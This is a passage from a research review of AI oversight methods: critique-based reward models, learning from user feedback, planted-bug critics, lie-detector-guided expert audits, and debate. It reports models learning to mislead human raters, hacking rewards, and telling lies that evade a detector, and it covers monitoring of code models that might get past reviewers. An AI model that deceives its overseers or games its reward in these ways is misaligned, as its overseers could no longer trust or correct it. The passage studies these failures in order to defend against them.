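Their remedy is to give the reward model a bonus during its own training when its critique resembles the human one:

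$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output has the wrong format} \\ 0 & \text{if the choice is wrong} \\ 1 & \text{if the choice is right but the critique doesn't match} \\ 1 + \lambda & \text{if the choice is right and the critique matches.} \end{cases}$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. To check for a match, GPT-5 mini picks out the main points of both critiques and calculates an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's points that the human also made) with recall (the share of the human's points that the model also made). If the model makes five points, the human makes four, and three match, then precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the model gets the bonus.

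Checking whether a critique is sound is much easier with a human critique to compare it with. On 49 critiques that the team had labelled by hand, GPT-5 mini was right 49% of the time without the human critique and 86% of the time when it compared the main points of the two.

Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs came with human critiques. A second model learned from those pairs to predict the bonus for the rest, and kept learning as the reward model's critiques changed. This was necessary because, in an earlier trial, giving the bonus only to pairs with human critiques did worse than giving no bonus.

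Averaged over seven benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter version chose correctly 63.4% of the time, compared with 61.6% without the critique bonus. The paper reports an overall figure of 64.8%, which doesn't match the average of its seven scores. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 73.0%, while the best rival built on the same base model scored 70.4%. These modest gains carried over to training. According to four AI judges, a policy trained against the smaller reward model won 52% of comparisons with one trained against a choice-only reward model, and lost 39%.

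*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* uses a stricter rule that multiplies the score for the reasons by 1 for a right choice or 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess with no matching reasons scores zero. Before training, a model's reasons covered 25% of the human ones. Training on choices alone reduced this to 21%, while the combined reward raised it to 37%. After choice-only training, 62% of the model's reasons praised one response without comparing it with the other, up from 18%, apparently because the model had learned to skip careful checking.

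Supervising critiques creates a new target for reward hacking. When *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* used recall alone, the reward model listed as many faults as it could. With F1, it eventually began repeating the same critique, and the team had to tell GPT-5 mini to watch for repetition. A human critique also lists only the faults that someone noticed, whereas the errors planted to train critics are known in advance.

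A model can write a good critique without basing its choice on it. When *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* rewarded only the reasons, the model made choices that contradicted its own reasoning. Rewarding both the reasons and the choice makes them agree more often, but the model might still choose on other grounds and write reasons to fit.

### Corrections from ordinary users

Chat logs contain many corrections that nobody had to pay for, but they are hard to extract because most messages aren't corrections. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. About 82% gave no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

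Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, also counted rephrased requests and requests for missing information as feedback. By that broader definition, more than half of users' messages in the later parts of long conversations contained feedback. When GPT-4o mini labelled every message in a conversation, it missed 64% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback.

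User feedback can also favor the wrong behavior. Liu and colleagues found users praising models for complying with requests they should have refused, and Peng and colleagues found users complaining about justified refusals. Peng and colleagues had an AI model find such complaints and fix the labels, which changed only 572 labels in a dataset of about 186,000. The fixes raised the share of test cases in which the smaller of their two reward models preferred a justified refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. A very small share of bad labels can apparently reverse what a reward model learns about a rare kind of case. This is worrying for training models to defer to humans, because shutdowns and overrides are also rare.

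Because a complaint, like a shutdown, comes without a better alternative, WildReward doesn't use pairs. It sorts feedback into four levels, from rejection (1) to clear satisfaction (4), and estimates the probability that an answer's level $y$ is above each of the first three. The score is

$$R(x) = 1 + P(y>1 \mid x) + P(y>2 \mid x) + P(y>3 \mid x).$$

If those probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this number has a meaning on its own.

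The resulting reward models did about as well as conventional ones on several benchmarks. With the amount of data held fixed, feedback from ten times as many users produced a better reward model. Policy training worked much better on new answers than on stored ones. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 58.1 on six tests before training, 58.6 after training on stored answers, and 62.6 when the reward model scored new answers during training.

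Liu and colleagues had less success when they trained policies without a reward model. They asked GPT-4o mini to rewrite answers that users had criticised, with or without seeing the criticism, and trained small models on the results. With WildChat data, showing GPT-4o mini the criticism raised one trained model's score on a benchmark of short questions from 6.38 to 6.86 out of 10, but lowered its score on longer and harder requests from 28.0 to 23.4. Perhaps models that learn to guess at unstated wishes follow detailed instructions less closely.

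Clicks are even harder to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a satisfied user may choose not to copy an answer, and that some answers invite a reaction more than others. Coding assistants should be a rich source of edits, and Misra and colleagues mention them as one, but their experiments used simulated users. It is still not known how noisy real programmers' edits are.

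### Do edits reward polish more than truth?

Editors often fix style, so a reward model trained on their work might prefer a well-written false statement to a badly written true one. Some systems do little to prevent this. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth, 2026) used human revisions to build scorers for a policy that edits online arguments to make them more appropriate. The fluency scorer learned from real edits as good examples and the same edits in reverse as bad ones. Another scorer rejects edits that change the meaning too much. This suits the task, but correcting a false claim can require changing the meaning, and none of the scorers checks facts. Chakrabarty and colleagues likewise tested their models on writing quality, not truth.

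Other training data carries the same risk. The hardest part of the RM-Bench benchmark tests whether a reward model can pick the factual answer when style and length favor the wrong one. Peng and colleagues tested eight conventional reward models, and three scored below 50%, worse than guessing. The best of the eight scored 62.8%, while the larger WildReward model scored 69.7%. Peng and colleagues suggest that users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. If so, a complaint from someone who tried to use an answer may be better evidence of its accuracy than a rater's first impression.

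Supervising the reasons also helps. JudgeBench, another benchmark, uses questions whose answers can be checked. The combined reward in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* raised one model's JudgeBench score from 70.0% to 79.1% and a larger model's from 75.7% to 82.0%.

There is less evidence about the edits themselves. In a small human evaluation of the full *HelpSteer3* system, reviewers found 16 responses better than the original model's, 7 worse and 21 about the same. Their main reasons for the improvements included greater factual accuracy, coherence and conciseness. This is encouraging, but it may not hold for the many editors who, unlike the HelpSteer3 annotators, don't have time to look things up.

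## Can a small number of expert audits make a reward model favour honesty?

Ordinary raters often approve a false answer that sounds right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people roughly three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers. RLHF made the model better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. Their rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) also found that people checking AI-suggested labels had a weak tendency to under-report errors, apparently to save themselves work.

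Experts with enough time make fewer such mistakes, but they can audit only a small share of the data. If raters prefer the false answer in 73% of pairs and experts correct a random 2% of all pairs, about 72% of the labels still favour the false answer. To try to get more out of each audit, developers have planted errors, so that the person judging already knows what is wrong, or trained a detector on a few audits and used it to choose which other answers experts should check.

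### Planting the errors

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a GPT-4 model at OpenAI to write critiques of computer code. People who rate such critiques may not know what is wrong with the code, so OpenAI paid contractors to put the bugs there themselves:

1. A contractor added a subtle bug to code written by ChatGPT, and described it as if they had found it in a code review.
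2. The contractor checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the team didn't strictly enforce this.
3. The same contractor compared four critiques of the altered code, three by AI models and one based on their own description. They rated each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it mentioned the planted bug, missed other serious problems or invented problems, and on how good it was overall.
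4. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings.
5. Reinforcement learning against that reward model produced the finished critic, CriticGPT.

Contractors agreed with each other more often when they had a known bug to look for. In automated tests, critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs.

On planted bugs, contractors preferred AI critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The human reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and to ChatGPT's critiques equally often. These bugs are the fairer test, although they include only ones that a person had already caught. OpenAI attributes CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT partly to fewer trivial complaints and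 fewer invented problems.

The team then ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which weren't code. People reviewed the answers the critic had flagged, with its critiques in front of them, and substantially lowered the ratings of 24%. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only flagged answers and reading a critique may have swayed the reviewers. Still, the results suggest that a critic can help experts find answers worth auditing.

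### Finding bugs and inventing them

A critique that lists more problems is more likely to include the real one, and also more likely to include an imaginary one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this balance by generating 28 critiques for each piece of code and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda n,$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of passages criticised and $\lambda$ is a bonus for length. Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and covers two passages, while another scores 1.6 and covers four. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the short one wins by 2.2 to 2.0, and with $\lambda = 0.3$ the long one wins by 2.8 to 2.6.

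CriticGPT invented fewer problems than ChatGPT but many more than human reviewers did. People who worked with CriticGPT wrote critiques about as thorough as its own, with fewer invented problems. The researchers don't know which balance between finding more bugs and inventing fewer would produce the best training labels. Raters can score a bad answer too high if a bug is missed, or a good answer too low if one is invented.

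The best balance probably depends on who uses the critique. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI reviewer that can read a whole code repository and run the code. They consider CriticGPT unsuitable for practical deployment, and they want a reviewer's comments to maximise

$$P(\text{correct})\, C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{check}} - P(\text{incorrect})\, C_{\text{false alarm}}.$$

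If a real bug would waste an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another twenty, then a comment is worth making when it has at least a 31% chance of being right. For automated checks during training, Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms to catch more mistakes, so they train the reviewer for human users as a separate task.

Inside OpenAI, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. The team also monitors whether its code-writing model is learning to get past a reviewer built on the same model. Programmers acted on 46% of comments on code written entirely by AI and 53% of comments on human code. The team sees no sign in these figures that the reviewer has become seriously less effective so far, but it acknowledges that the measure is indirect.

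AI reviewers have improved since. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested them on bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. The best one, using Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs people had caught before adding the code to a project, but only 64.2% of those caught later. Bugs that human reviewers miss therefore seem harder for AI reviewers too, and audits are most useful for those bugs.

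Critiques that invent bugs remain a problem, so *CIVER* (2026) tests a critique by editing the code. If the fault is real, its score should change a lot after a repair aimed at that fault and very little after an unrelated edit. The method distinguished faulty code from its repaired version 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Do planted errors teach a model to find real ones?

CriticGPT learned not to mention many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found a much larger gap between planted errors and models' own errors. They planted errors in worked solutions to multiplication problems and small Sudoku puzzles, then trained models to notice and fix them. One model noticed 94% of planted Sudoku errors but only 8% of errors in a model's own solutions.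 Another model's rate on multiplication fell from 83% to 20%.

The planted multiplication errors included at least 95% of the exact mistakes the models made, so planting the wrong kinds of error didn't cause the gap. The models seem to have struggled with mistakes in the contexts where they naturally arise. But these were small models that learned by imitation to correct their own work on toy tasks. The gap may be smaller for a large critic that reviews someone else's answers and trains by reinforcement learning.

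A model can also plant the errors. In *SPC*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), one model rewrites a correct step in a mathematical solution as a wrong one, and another tries to spot the error. The winner of each round gets a reward of +1 and the loser −1. To check that the new step is wrong, the system completes the solution many times from each version. It keeps the pair only if the original step leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered step never does. The critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning, rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. The method needs no new human labels for the planted errors, but it needs questions with checkable answers, so it wouldn't work for checking whether an email misleads a customer.

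In *Critique-RL* (2025), critics with no known error to find became too conservative when their rewards depended only on another model's answers before and after it read their critiques. They encouraged the model to leave its answers alone.

Planted errors also don't directly improve the policy that writes the answers. OpenAI's reward model scored critiques rather than answers, so a developer would still have to turn better critiques into better labels for that policy. McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether this produces a better policy. In one experiment, AI critiques didn't significantly help contractors who had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct. Bugs are also usually honest mistakes, so a critic that finds them well may still be poor at finding lies.

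### Letting a lie detector choose what experts check

Experts can save time by checking only the answers on which AI labellers are unsure. In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025), about 42% fewer expert labels were needed to classify political bias in news articles when each article was sent to the more suitable of two AI models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used human-verified labels to find where a reward model went wrong, then had AI models label similar pairs of answers with verified examples as a guide. Both methods suit ordinary labelling errors but might miss a persuasive lie, because an AI labeller could be confident that it is true.

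*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) instead used a lie detector to choose which answers to review. Its dataset contains 65,000 invented situations in which an AI assistant knows something awkward. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. The assistant's instructions contain the facts, whereas in the refund email nobody knew whether the assistant had seen the ledger.

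The experiment used the data in three steps:

1. Expert labels on 5% of the examples trained the detector, a simple statistical classifier that estimates from the language model's internal activity whether an answer is a lie.
2. The detector checked both answers in each of 58,500 other examples. Flagged answers went to an expert who preferred the truth, and the rest went to an ordinary rater who preferred the lie.
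3. The resulting labels trained a reward model, which then scored the policy's answers during reinforcement learning.

The remaining 5% of the examples were the test set. The detector influenced the policy only through the labels. Fixed rewards stood in for both the experts and the raters, so no people took part in the labelling.

### When does lying pay?

An undetected lie has a reward of 2, the truth has 1 and a detected lie has −1. If the detector catches a share $p$ of lies, lying earns on average

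$$2(1-p) - p = 2 - 3p.$$

This is less than 1 whenever $p$ is above one third. For example, at a detection rate of 60%, lying earns only 0.2 on average, so telling the truth appears clearly better.

The reward model doesn't train on these numbers directly. The Bradley-Terry formula first turns them into random preference labels. An undetected lie leads the truth by 1 point, so it wins 73% of the time. A detected lie beats the truth with probability

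$$\frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1} + e^{1}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{2}} \approx 12\%.$$

Cundy and Gleave's text gives 5% for the second case, but their formula gives 12%, because the reward gap between the truth and a detected lie is 2. A gap of 3 would give 5%. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same rewards, also gives 12%. The labels are therefore noisier than the original text suggests, and most of them favour the truth only when the detection rate is above about 38%.

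In the experiment, a detection rate well above either threshold still produced a policy that lied almost all the time:

| How the policy learned | Detection rate during labelling | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| From fresh outputs | 95% | 8% |
| From fresh outputs | 57% | 93% |
| From stored pairs | 82% | 15% |

The one-third calculation assumes that every lie is equally likely to be detected. But the detector is more likely to miss some lies than others, and a missed lie earns 2 however many others it catches. A policy can therefore earn more than $2 - 3p$ if the reward model has learned to score undetected lies higher, which is a form of reward hacking.

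A higher detection rate leaves the reward model with fewer undetected lies to learn from. Out of 58,500 lies, a detector that catches 60% misses 23,400, and one that catches 99% misses 585. Cundy and Gleave measured the effect with a stronger reward model trained on the exact rewards. It recognised about 70% of undetected lies when the detection rate was 60%, about 35% when it was 88%, and almost none when it was close to 100%. They doubt that this explains everything, because when the detection rate fell from 88% to 70%, recognition rose only from 35% to 55%, while the share of lies rose from about 25% to about 90%.

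### Three conditions that favoured honesty

The clearest condition for honesty was a high detection rate. For policies trained on fresh outputs, the share of lies rose above 85% when the detection rate was low, with a sharp change at a detection rate of around 70%. Cundy and Gleave recommend a rate above 90%.

Less exploration also reduced lying. A policy that trained on fresh outputs generated eight answers to each question and learned which scored best. The stored-data method, DPO, had only one pair of answers per question, so its policies had less opportunity to learn which lies would go undetected. They lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. But DPO doesn't use a reward model, so this result doesn't show that a reward model trained on the same labels would be safe to optimise against.

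The last condition was a strong KL penalty that kept the policy close to a starting model that rarely lied. With a detection rate of around 68%, the policy told undetected lies about 90% of the time under a weak penalty and almost never lied under a strong one. At a detection rate of around 91%, the strength of the penalty mattered much less. The penalty can only preserve honesty that the starting model already has. Cundy and Gleave also question whether developers of the most capable models could use such a strong penalty, since those developers now tend to use weak ones.

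### How many audits does this take?

The detector needed expert labels on only 5% of the examples, but experts also had to review every answer that it flagged. Let $f$ be the share of answers that are lies, $N$ the number of answers to label, $n$ the number of lies needed to train the detector and $q$ its false-alarm rate. The expected number of expert checks is

$$\frac{n}{f} + N\big(pf + q(1-f)\big).$$

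With rounded figures from the main experiment ($f = 0.5$, $N = 120{,}000$, $n = 3{,}000$, $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.01$), this comes to 54,600 checks, or 46% of the answers, which is not a small number of audits. The table compares using the detector with making the same number of checks on randomly chosen answers. Telling the truth always earns 1.

| Situation | Expert checks | Average reward for lying, random checks | Average reward for lying, detector |
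|---|---|---|---|
| Half of answers are lies | 54,600 | 0.64 | −0.40 |
| A tenth are lies | 40,680 | 0.98 | −0.40 |
| A tenth are lies, with a cheaper detector | 18,000 | 1.55 | −0.40 |

The cheaper detector trains on 300 lies instead of 3,000 and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. (Cundy and Gleave print −0.29, 0.24 and 1.475 for random checks, but their formula gives the values in the table. The corrections don't change which option earns more.)

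In the main experiment, random checks would have been enough to make lying a losing strategy. When experts choose answers at random, no kind of lie is safer than another, which is an advantage the table doesn't show. The detector is clearly better only when lies are rare and training it takes few resources. In the last row of the table, lying would be worthwhile under random checks, while the detector would make it a losing strategy as long as the policy didn't adapt to the detector.

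A variant called SOLiD-Defer skips the later reviews and penalises every flagged answer automatically. In the main experiment, this would save 48,600 checks and leave 6,000, equal to 5% of the answers. Early results were mixed, since one policy lied much more than the others at a detection rate of about 95%. In the follow-up, the variant worked about as well as full expert review when the detection rate was at least 90%. Undetected lies made up roughly 10–20% of answers under both methods. This is the best evidence so far that a small number of audits can make a reward model favour honesty.

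### Larger models and unfamiliar answers

Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the experiment on models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, keeping the policy's drift from its starting point about the same. At a 99% detection rate, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. The decline is encouraging, but 14% is still high for a policy trained with a nearly perfect detector.

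They also measured how often the reward model scored an undetected lie above an honest answer. This happened less often when the detection rate was higher, and policies trained with such reward models lied less. In most of their comparisons, the starting model's honesty seemed to matter about as much, and it may also explain why the larger policies were more honest. At detection rates of 80% or lower, larger reward models were more likely to prefer undetected lies, but larger starting models lied less.

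The detector's training data was a serious weakness. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a detector on other models' answers and used it on an 8-billion-parameter model's answers, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones at high detection rates. With 58,500 truthful answers, experts would check more than 29,000 of them unnecessarily. A detector trained on a 70-billion-parameter model's own answers raised few false alarms at detection rates up to 90%, but this approach requires new audits whenever the model's answers change enough.

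In both studies, every pair contained one truthful answer and one deceptive one, and the simulated raters judged only honesty. Real raters often compare two honest answers or two misleading ones, and they also care whether an answer is useful. The lies in these studies were also easy to define, because each contradicted something in the conversation.

Detecting less obvious lies may be harder. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier detectors and notes that their training data affects how well they distinguish lying from features that often accompany it. *Did you lie?* (2026) found that detection improved with scale across 31 models of up to a trillion parameters, but researchers had prompted those models to lie. It is not yet known whether the trend holds for lies that a model learns during training.

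## When does a debate transcript help a weaker judge?

An audit depends on an expert who can find the error. For some tasks no expert can, or none has the time, so researchers have proposed that a second AI system look for the error and explain it to the judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set this up as a game:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and the answers may be the same.
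3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. The payoff is zero-sum, so one system's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win as often as possible.

After training, a developer can use the opening answer and skip the debate.

The case for debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a system that lies gives its opponent an easy way to win, so its best strategy is to be honest. In one example, a person asks where to go on holiday. One system says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped reading after the objection would have chosen Alaska because of a passport problem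 that could be solved.

Debates can be short because they follow a single line of argument. Suppose a system states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and how many fall in each half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent picks a half with a wrong count. They then split that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

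Complexity theory gives a more general version of this argument. Let $H$ be the judge's verdict on a question $q$ after statements $x_0, x_1, x_2$ and so on. The side arguing for "yes" can win if

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1,$$

which means that it has an opening statement such that, whatever the opponent replies, it has a further statement that leads to a win. If both sides play perfectly and the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes some simulations with exponentially many steps. A judge who checks answers without an opponent's help can settle only problems in NP, which is thought to be a much smaller class. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since real systems don't play perfectly and people aren't algorithms.

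### Arguments too tangled to refute

In the prime-counting debate, the opponent has to know which half is wrong. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes debates between people on physics questions and reports that debate often fails at this point. A dishonest debater could build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but in which neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

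Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known not to be prime. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number $X$ and none above $X$. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably say which could also factor the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that.

Checking a few steps of a long argument doesn't help the judge much. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, checking one step at random finds it 0.1% of the time. The judge also can't dismiss every long argument that leaves a little doubt about each step, because honest arguments can leave the same doubt. If each of 1,000 steps independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is 37%.

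Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) reply in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* by giving the two systems different jobs. A prover breaks its answer into subclaims, and an estimator estimates how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimate is too high or too low. The two systems repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one a person can judge.

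Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims and knows that one is false, but not which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average it earns

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

The estimator can therefore defend itself against a tangled argument without finding the mistake in it. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if its answer agrees with the estimator's view, so an honest prover can still get some reward.

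The guarantee for honest provers assumes provability and stability. Provability means that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly. Stability means that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most an $\epsilon$ chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a $\rho\epsilon$ chance of changing. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so $\rho = 4$. A proof with 100 steps that fails if any step fails has $\rho = 100$, which makes it much less stable.

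With $d$ levels of subclaims, an honest prover earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average. A prover that answers a share $a$ of questions correctly can be held to

$$\frac{a}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a margin that the estimator can shrink by doing more computation. If $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is only 1/256, so $\eta$ has to be smaller still. The bound on the estimator's work grows with $1/\eta^2$, and roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim per round.

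Even when these assumptions fail, an estimator can beat a false argument, but it may also beat an honest prover that has no stable argument. The July 2026 version of the proof corrects an error in an earlier version's definition of stability. It is still unclear how many real questions have stable arguments. The theorem also assumes that the person's final judgement is correct, so it doesn't cover judges who share a systematic bias.

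### Early gains came from hidden information

In most early experiments, the debaters could see something the judge couldn't. Irving and colleagues showed the debaters whole images of handwritten digits, while the judge, a model, saw only six pixels of each. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time.

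*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate on questions about science fiction stories. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, had read the story and could show short quotations from it to the judge, who hadn't read it.

Their baseline was consultancy, in which one expert argues for a randomly chosen answer with no opponent, so the expert argued for the wrong answer half of the time. The judge could ask questions before deciding. The researchers meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person rates a system that may be better at sounding right than at being right. Judges were correct 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, there was no difference between debate and consultancy.

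Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had more success with AI debaters on the same kind of question:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This is encouraging because training a debater to win also makes it more persuasive. But Julian Michael pointed out in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024), that the AI judge in this study believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge who always believed the consultant would be right exactly half the time, so some of debate's advantage over consultancy may come from the judge trusting the consultant too readily.

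The results were weaker when judges could see everything the debaters could. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But on tasks where no information was hidden from the judges, debate gave them little or no advantage over answering alone, and the weakest judge did better alone. Extra rounds of debate made no significant difference. Kenton and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning judges on debates would help.

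Consultancy is also a weak baseline. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) that beating it shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. They also object to using the judge's accuracy as the measure, because a judge who believes everything an honest AI system says will be very accurate but provide no oversight.

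One paper instead compares how strongly the judge believes an AI system arguing for the truth with how strongly it believes one arguing for a falsehood. If the judge gives their answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the difference in score is $\log 0.8 - \log 0.6 \approx 0.29$. This difference measures how much a system gains by being honest. In the paper's small test on school mathematics, debate did best by this measure.

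### Code and logic puzzles, with nothing hidden

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found clearer gains on tasks with nothing hidden. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with coloured grids. Each judge was a weaker model from the same family as the debaters.

This version of debate differs from the 2018 game. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, writes a solution, and another copy, the critic, decides for itself whether to agree. They then exchange rebuttals, and the judge labels the solution right or wrong. In the matching form of consultancy, the proposer defends its own solution with no critic. This is a fairer baseline because the proposer doesn't have to defend an answer it would reject.

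The judges' scores are macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for right solutions and one for wrong ones. A judge who approved everything from a proposer that was right 61% of the time would have 61% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.38. A point in the table is 0.01 of macro-F1. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had checked the solution for itself.

| Task | Debater and judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked: consultancy, then debate |
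|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | 1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

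The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, and Elasky and colleagues consider this the safer estimate. Adding a second independent consultant didn't close the gap on code, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain.

In the three successful pairings, debate helped mainly by making judges less likely to approve wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions they approved fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of right solutions they rejected stayed about the same. The critic could give the judge something specific to check, such as an input that made the program fail.

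Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In 94–99% of cases in the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate. A developer who only needs a label could therefore ask for a single critique instead of a full debate. Rebuttals might still be useful for training debaters, but the experiment didn't test this.

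### A better critic and a judge who checks

Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate helps when two conditions hold together. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution. The judge must also check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

Both conditions held in the three successful pairings, and neither held in the other two. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at classifying solutions, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better than its judge. These two judges also checked less once they had a critique to read, as the table shows. In all five pairings, the debater was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that advantage alone isn't enough to make debate work.

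This explanation is a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings. Since the conditions always held or failed together, the data can't show whether each is necessary. The successful pairings were also the most capable, so general ability might explain the difference.

It is also unclear how much checking the judges did. In the successful pairings, the judges scored within 3 points of the critic, so they were mostly adopting its verdict. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the team's June 2026 update, says the judges were probably "just rubber stamping". On code, the stronger Qwen judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong, though the critic probably made its mistakes on harder problems.

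If the judge mostly copies the critic, a developer could drop the judge and use the critic's verdict as the reward. The judge is valuable when the critic might be dishonest, and these experiments gave the critic no reason to lie. One reader of the update objected that the method was a more elaborate grader, not an adversarial debate. The team agreed that it wasn't adversarial and said they also want to test a zero-sum version. The results so far are good evidence about honest critics but weak evidence about the 2018 proposal.

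The same reader worried that macro-F1 might favour debate simply because consultancy makes judges approve more often. The team calculated what judges would score if they approved solutions at random, at the same rates as the real judges. On code with the stronger Qwen models, the difference in approval rates accounted for about 1 point of the 14-point gain. Ordinary accuracy also rose, by 7.6 percentage points on that task and about 11 on the logic puzzles.

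### How good does the judge need to be?

The June update adds mathematics problems and puts more weight on the judge's ability. It argues that debate helps only above a threshold, which varies by subject, where the judge starts to check arguments instead of summarising them. Here are the macro-F1 scores:

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate | Debate without rebuttals |
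|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | 0.896 |
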